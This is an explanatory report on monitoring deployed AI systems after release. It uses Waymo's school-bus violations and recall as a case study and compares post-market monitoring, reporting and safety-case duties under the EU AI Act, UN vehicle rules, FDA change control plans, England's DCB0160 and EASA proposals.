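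On 30 October, a safety committee at Waymo decided to release a fix outside the normal schedule. The fix gave staying stopped for a school bus priority over keeping out of another vehicle's way. Waymo installed it between 5 and 17 November and filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles on 10 December. The company knew of 12 traffic citations related to the fault, all between 25 September and 14 November, and of no collisions.

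The school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 19 school bus safety violations by Waymo vehicles by late November. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that in one, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing. The district demanded that Waymo stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. The head of NHTSA's defects office emailed Waymo to ask whether it had done so or planned to (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). School Transportation News reports that Waymo disagreed with the demand.

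Waymo had a reason to continue, since people who could not get a driverless taxi might have travelled with a human driver instead, and it told The Independent that its cars have 12 times fewer crashes that injure pedestrians than human benchmarks. But that figure covers all pedestrian crashes, so it does not show that the cars are safe around school buses. A better comparison would be violations per encounter with a stopped bus, for Waymo's cars and for human drivers. Until Waymo had shown that the fix worked, a pause during school hours would have been a sensible precaution, because it would have removed most of the danger even if the cause was unknown.

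The violations continued after the district lent Waymo seven buses for four hours of tests in December. An official told School Transportation News of "another two or three violations", and Education Week (2026) reported that Austin had recorded 23 by late January, when the NTSB began its own investigation. A school official complained to The Texas Tribune (2026) that "the Waymos were not learning", whereas human drivers tend not to reoffend after a ticket. The comparison is reasonable if one treats the fleet as a single driver, because a fault in their shared software affects every car.

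At least one of the later violations had a different immediate cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes how a Waymo car with nobody inside stopped for a bus in Austin on 12 January. The car sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five vehicles with human drivers also passed the bus, and nobody was hurt.

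The November fix concerned the priorities in the car's software, so it could not correct a wrong answer from a person. This incident casts doubt on the claim that remote assistance is a safe fallback. Human approval is a weak protection if one wrong answer can release the car. Waymo could require a second opinion before a car passes any stopped school bus, or keep the car stopped while its sensors still detect the stop arm. The NTSB had not determined the probable cause when it published this preliminary account in March.

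On 6 November 2026, NHTSA replaced its first investigation with a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) quotes the agency's finding that "a majority" of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, but the total number is not public.

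The fix did not end the violations, but it may have made them less frequent. Nine weeks passed between the wide release of the faulty software and the completion of the fix, and almost a year passed between the fix and the query. If 15 incidents had occurred in the first period and 25 in the second, the rate would have fallen from about 1.7 a week to 0.5, even though most of the incidents came after the fix. To compare the periods, NHTSA will need the number of encounters with stopped buses in each, because fleet size and school holidays also affect the incident count.

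St-Pierre (2026) reports in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* that Waymo says it has had no school-bus citations since March 2026. This is encouraging, but schools were closed for part of that time, and a violation leads to a citation only if somebody records and reports it. The first known violation, in September 2025, did not lead to a citation.

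## What do regulators require after deployment?

As of December 2026, several of the most detailed legal duties for AI in service do not yet apply. The European Union has postponed most of its rules for high-risk AI, and a United Nations regulation on automated driving is still in a six-month objection period. Older rules on medical devices, hospital software and aircraft already apply, though most were not written with machine learning in mind.

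### The EU AI Act

The AI Act is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Its main duties fall on the *provider*, the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name. The *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system, has fewer duties.

Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to monitor it after sale. The amended text, published as the European Commission's *Article 72*, requires the provider to actively collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's lifetime to check that it still meets the Act's requirements on matters such as accuracy, robustness and human oversight. The provider also needs a written monitoring plan. Deployers may supply some of the data, which matters for a biopsy classifier because only the hospital knows the final diagnosis.

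The original wording, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter IX*, required the Commission to adopt a binding template for these plans by 2 February 2026. The Commission now has until 2 September 2027 to issue guidance that includes a template.

Article 73 of the EU AI Act covers serious incidents, including deaths, serious harm to health and serious damage to property. As adopted in 2024, it requires the provider to report an incident to the national authority as soon as it establishes a likely link with the AI system, and normally no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider must also investigate, but until it has informed the authority, it may not alter the system in a way that could hide the cause.

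An amending law, the AI Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives the new dates for high-risk systems. Stand-alone systems, such as those used in recruitment or education, have until 2 December 2027. AI built into certain regulated products, including medical devices, has until 2 August 2028. The previous general date was 2 August 2026.

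*EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, by another law firm, White & Case, describes the delay as covering duties in Chapter III of the Act, but Articles 72 and 73 are in Chapter IX. This probably makes little difference to monitoring, because Article 72 obliges providers to check compliance with Chapter III requirements that do not apply yet. A cautious provider would still report a death under Article 73.

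Systems on the market before these dates are exempt from most of the rules unless their design changes significantly. This spares companies from reworking old products but also gives them a reason to put off major repairs.

Most of the Act's direct duties do not apply to cars and aircraft, because the EU regulates their safety through separate laws. The stop-sign detector would therefore not need an Article 72 plan.

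### Automated vehicles

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) governs the approval of fully automated vehicles in the EU. It covers vehicles that work within a set area, travel a fixed route between hubs or park themselves. Manufacturers must gather evidence of safety in service and report specified data to the authority that approved the vehicle. The regulation remains in force, as amended in March 2026 by *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026).

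The UN rules are newer and broader. In June 2026, the UN forum on vehicle regulations voted for UN Regulation No. 185, meant for countries that approve vehicles before sale, and a parallel text, Global Technical Regulation No. 26. Regulation No. 185 should enter into force around the end of January 2027. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave governments six months to object, and the regulation will fail only if more than a fifth of them do. This process takes longer than UN News (2026) suggested when it reported that the regulation would probably enter into force in about a month.

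The parallel text does not directly bind manufacturers. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each participating country is expected to start adopting it into national law or tell the UN why it cannot.

Both texts rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and monitoring in service than on tests with a fixed pass mark, according to the meeting records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Manufacturers must report "critical" and "significant" occurrences, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* describes. Vehicles must also record safety-relevant data.

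GlobalAutoRegs (2026), which tracks the negotiations, lists a paper in which Japan warns that engineers may struggle to reproduce the behaviour of an "end-to-end" system or find the root cause of an accident. In such a system, one AI model does the whole driving task. Other papers show that parts of the rules remain unsettled. Britain found requirements with no instructions for assessing them, and assessment rules with no matching requirement. The official guidance is due for adoption in March 2027, after the regulation's likely start.

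The US federal government does not require a safety case for automated cars. In July 2026, NHTSA began consulting on new voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on safety cases and monitoring. The consultation runs until July 2027. Meanwhile, companies report crashes under an existing NHTSA order, and NHTSA can investigate defects, as it is doing with Tesla's visibility monitor.

The UN texts cover systems that do the whole driving task. If a human driver supervises the stop-sign car throughout, its system counts as driver assistance and falls under UN Regulation No. 171 instead.

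### Approving model updates in advance

In the United States, a manufacturer normally needs a new submission to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. A model that is retrained every few months could therefore need one submission after another. With a *predetermined change control plan*, the manufacturer describes future changes when it first applies and the FDA approves them together with the device, so the manufacturer can avoid these repeated submissions.

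Congress gave the FDA explicit authority for such plans in 2022. The agency's current advice is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which updated a version from December 2024. The law firm Ballard Spahr confirms in Ballard Spahr's *FDA issues guidance on AI for medical devices* that a manufacturer needs no new application for each change the plan covers. A plan has three parts:

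1. The description of modifications lists the specific changes that the manufacturer intends to make.
2. The modification protocol explains how it will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release the update.
3. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, individually and together.

An early example is Caption Guidance, software that helps medical staff without specialist training to take ultrasound images of the heart. The FDA authorised it in February 2020. In its 2021 action plan for AI-based medical software, the agency highlighted the product's use of a predetermined plan for future modifications.

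The protection depends on the tests in the protocol. Suppose a plan lets a manufacturer release a retrained biopsy classifier if it finds at least 190 of 200 cancers, or 95%. (The example is invented.) A model that really finds only 93% of cancers has about a 17% chance of passing. If the manufacturer trains five such models and tests each on 200 new cases, the chance that at least one passes is

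1 − 0.83⁵ ≈ 60%

A sound plan limits the number of attempts, or makes the test stricter with each one. It should also limit negative flips.

Ordinary reporting duties still apply alongside the plan. Manufacturers must normally tell the FDA within 30 days of learning that a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that could do so if it happened again. Hospitals must report such deaths within 10 working days. These duties begin when someone suspects the device, which may not happen until years after a missed cancer.

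The AI Act has a similar rule for systems that continue to learn after sale. A change does not trigger a new assessment if the provider defined it in advance and the original assessment covered it.

### Hospitals in England

DCB0160 is the English safety standard for organisations that deploy and use health IT systems, and its companion, DCB0129, covers manufacturers. Under DCB0160, a hospital must appoint a clinical safety officer, a registered clinician trained in risk management. It must also keep a hazard log and write its own safety case for the system as installed. Jia and colleagues' safety case for Paige Prostate is similarly local, with hazards that depend on how one hospital connected the software.

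After installation, the hospital must collect and review reported safety concerns and incidents, and decide whether each one weakens the safety case. If one does, the hospital must take corrective action. It must also repeat the risk assessment when the system changes, even if the supplier has declared the update safe in general.

DCB0160 predates most clinical AI, and its monitoring process relies on reported concerns. This works well for faults that staff notice, such as a frozen screen or a result sent to the wrong patient, but badly when a classifier's sensitivity falls from 95% to 90%, because nobody sees the additional misses. A hospital can add regular audits to its plan, but the standard does not specify their size or frequency.

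### Aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first proposed rules on trustworthy AI, Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, in November 2025. The proposal is not binding. It builds on a March 2024 concept paper about machine learning that assists or works with people and uses models that stay fixed during operation.

In its concept paper, EASA asks the applicant to decide before approval which data the aircraft will record, and to set target values, thresholds and evaluation periods. Once the aircraft is in service, the applicant looks for trends that reduce the safety margin and corrects any problems. The system itself should check that its inputs stay within the operating domain. For a network that finds the runway during landing, the applicant might compare the network's estimate with the aircraft's position on every approach, and investigate when the average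 difference grows over three months.

This is closer to Picardi and colleagues' monitoring strategy than anything in the AI Act is, because the thresholds exist to test design assumptions. EU aviation law already requires organisations to report serious safety occurrences within 72 hours.

### Four duties compared

| Rules | What must be monitored | What must be reported | Who may change the model | Who may stop its use |
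|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (postponed) | Performance and continued compliance | Serious incidents | Provider, with a new assessment for substantial changes | Provider, deployer or national authority |
| UN Regulation No. 185 (not yet in force) | Safety of the driving system on the road | Critical and significant occurrences, and periodic results | Manufacturer, with the authority's approval if the change affects the original approval | Manufacturer or approval authority |
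| FDA rules (in force) | Complaints and adverse events, plus anything in the change plan | Deaths, serious injuries and some malfunctions | Manufacturer, within the plan or after a new submission | Manufacturer, hospital or FDA |
| DCB0160 (in force) | Reported concerns and incidents | Safety incidents, through the hospital's own process | Supplier, but the hospital must reassess the risk | Hospital |
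| EASA proposals (not binding) | Recorded data against targets and thresholds | Safety occurrences, under existing law | Holder of the design approval, with EASA's consent for major changes | Operator or EASA |

The power to stop a system matters most while the cause of a problem is still unknown. A hospital can switch off a classifier the same afternoon it notices a problem and read slides without it. People exposed to a self-driving car's errors can't stop the car from operating, as Austin's school district found when it asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road during school hours. A regulator can intervene for them, but only after it learns of the problem and gathers enough evidence to act.

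### When the law requires a safety case

DCB0160 already requires a safety case, and UN Regulation No. 185 will require one when it takes effect. The EU's regulation on fully automated vehicles comes close to requiring one, since manufacturers must document that the system is free of unreasonable risk throughout its lifetime. The AI Act and the FDA's rules require risk management, test results and monitoring, but generally not a structured argument that connects them. The FDA has recommended such arguments for particular devices, including infusion pumps.

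Monitoring without a safety case can be enough when errors show up quickly, the harm is small and someone can easily switch the system off. This might be true of software that sorts a hospital's incoming letters. It is a weak arrangement for a car or a cancer test, because engineers need the safety case to know what to measure and how much change to tolerate. For example, they can't judge whether a miss rate of 0.8% is acceptable without a limit, such as 0.5%, and the reason for it.

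A safety case is inadequate without active monitoring, yet DCB0160 requires almost none. The AI Act has the opposite weakness because it requires active data collection but no safety argument to test with the data. A manufacturer that sells a classifier to English and European hospitals could do better than either requires by using its Article 72 data to test the claims in the English hospital's safety case.

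### Burden and under-reporting

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents most companies selling cars in the United States, argued against heavy reporting in its comments to NHTSA on the draft global rules. It supports the rules in principle but objects to many of the details. American manufacturers already report to NHTSA, and a second system could make them report the same crash twice. The draft also counts an injury as reportable if it needs "medical attention", which the Alliance fears could include someone who buys a bandage at a pharmacy. A crash would also be reportable if the car was towed away because of a damaged sensor, however gentle the impact.

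The Alliance also argues that extensive documentation can freeze a design and slow safety improvements, and that no country has the expertise to review safety cases as deeply as the draft expects. The second point is plausible, but it is a better argument for training reviewers than for dropping the review.

European lawmakers have accepted part of the argument about duplication. SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms* reports that the Commission may limit the AI Act where sector-specific law contains similar requirements. The reforms remove machinery from the Act's direct scope, and the Commission can add AI requirements to the machinery rules instead.

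Narrow reporting requirements can miss safety problems. The Alliance would prefer thresholds that mirror NHTSA's existing crash-reporting order. But Waymo knew of no collisions when it recalled its software for passing stopped school buses, so a system based on crashes would have missed the problem. Companies may also under-report unintentionally, as NHTSA suspects Tesla did.

Minor events also reveal a change sooner because there are more of them. Suppose a fleet normally has two serious injuries and 20 minor incidents a year, and both rates double. Four or more serious injuries would occur by chance in about 14% of ordinary years, so four injuries are weak evidence that the rate has changed. Forty or more minor incidents would occur by chance in fewer than one ordinary year in 10,000.

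This works only if the minor events share causes with the serious ones, and bandages may not. The European Commission has presented research, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, that looked for better early signs in recordings of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with an AUROC of 0.883. That is less impressive than it sounds, because cars must get close just before many kinds of collision. Regulators would need to show that a fleet with more close approaches this month has more crashes later. The same test should apply to any safety performance indicator that a manufacturer proposes under UL 4600.

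A sensible compromise is to require prompt, detailed reports of serious events and only periodic counts of minor ones. The draft UN rules already combine individual and periodic reports, so the remaining dispute is largely about where to set the thresholds. Regulators could also accept one report in a shared format, which would address the complaint about duplication without losing information.

The hardest objection to answer comes from the Alliance, which warns that American courts can make a company hand over its internal safety analyses, and that opponents in a lawsuit may then use them as admissions of fault. Engineers who expect this have a reason to write less down, but a safety case depends on candid records of what might go wrong. EU aviation law deals with a similar problem by protecting people who report honest mistakes, though not those who cause harm deliberately or through gross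 negligence. Regulators could give similar protection to a manufacturer's analysis of a near miss. They should not extend it to the number of incidents or the miles driven, because outsiders need both to check whether the system is getting worse.
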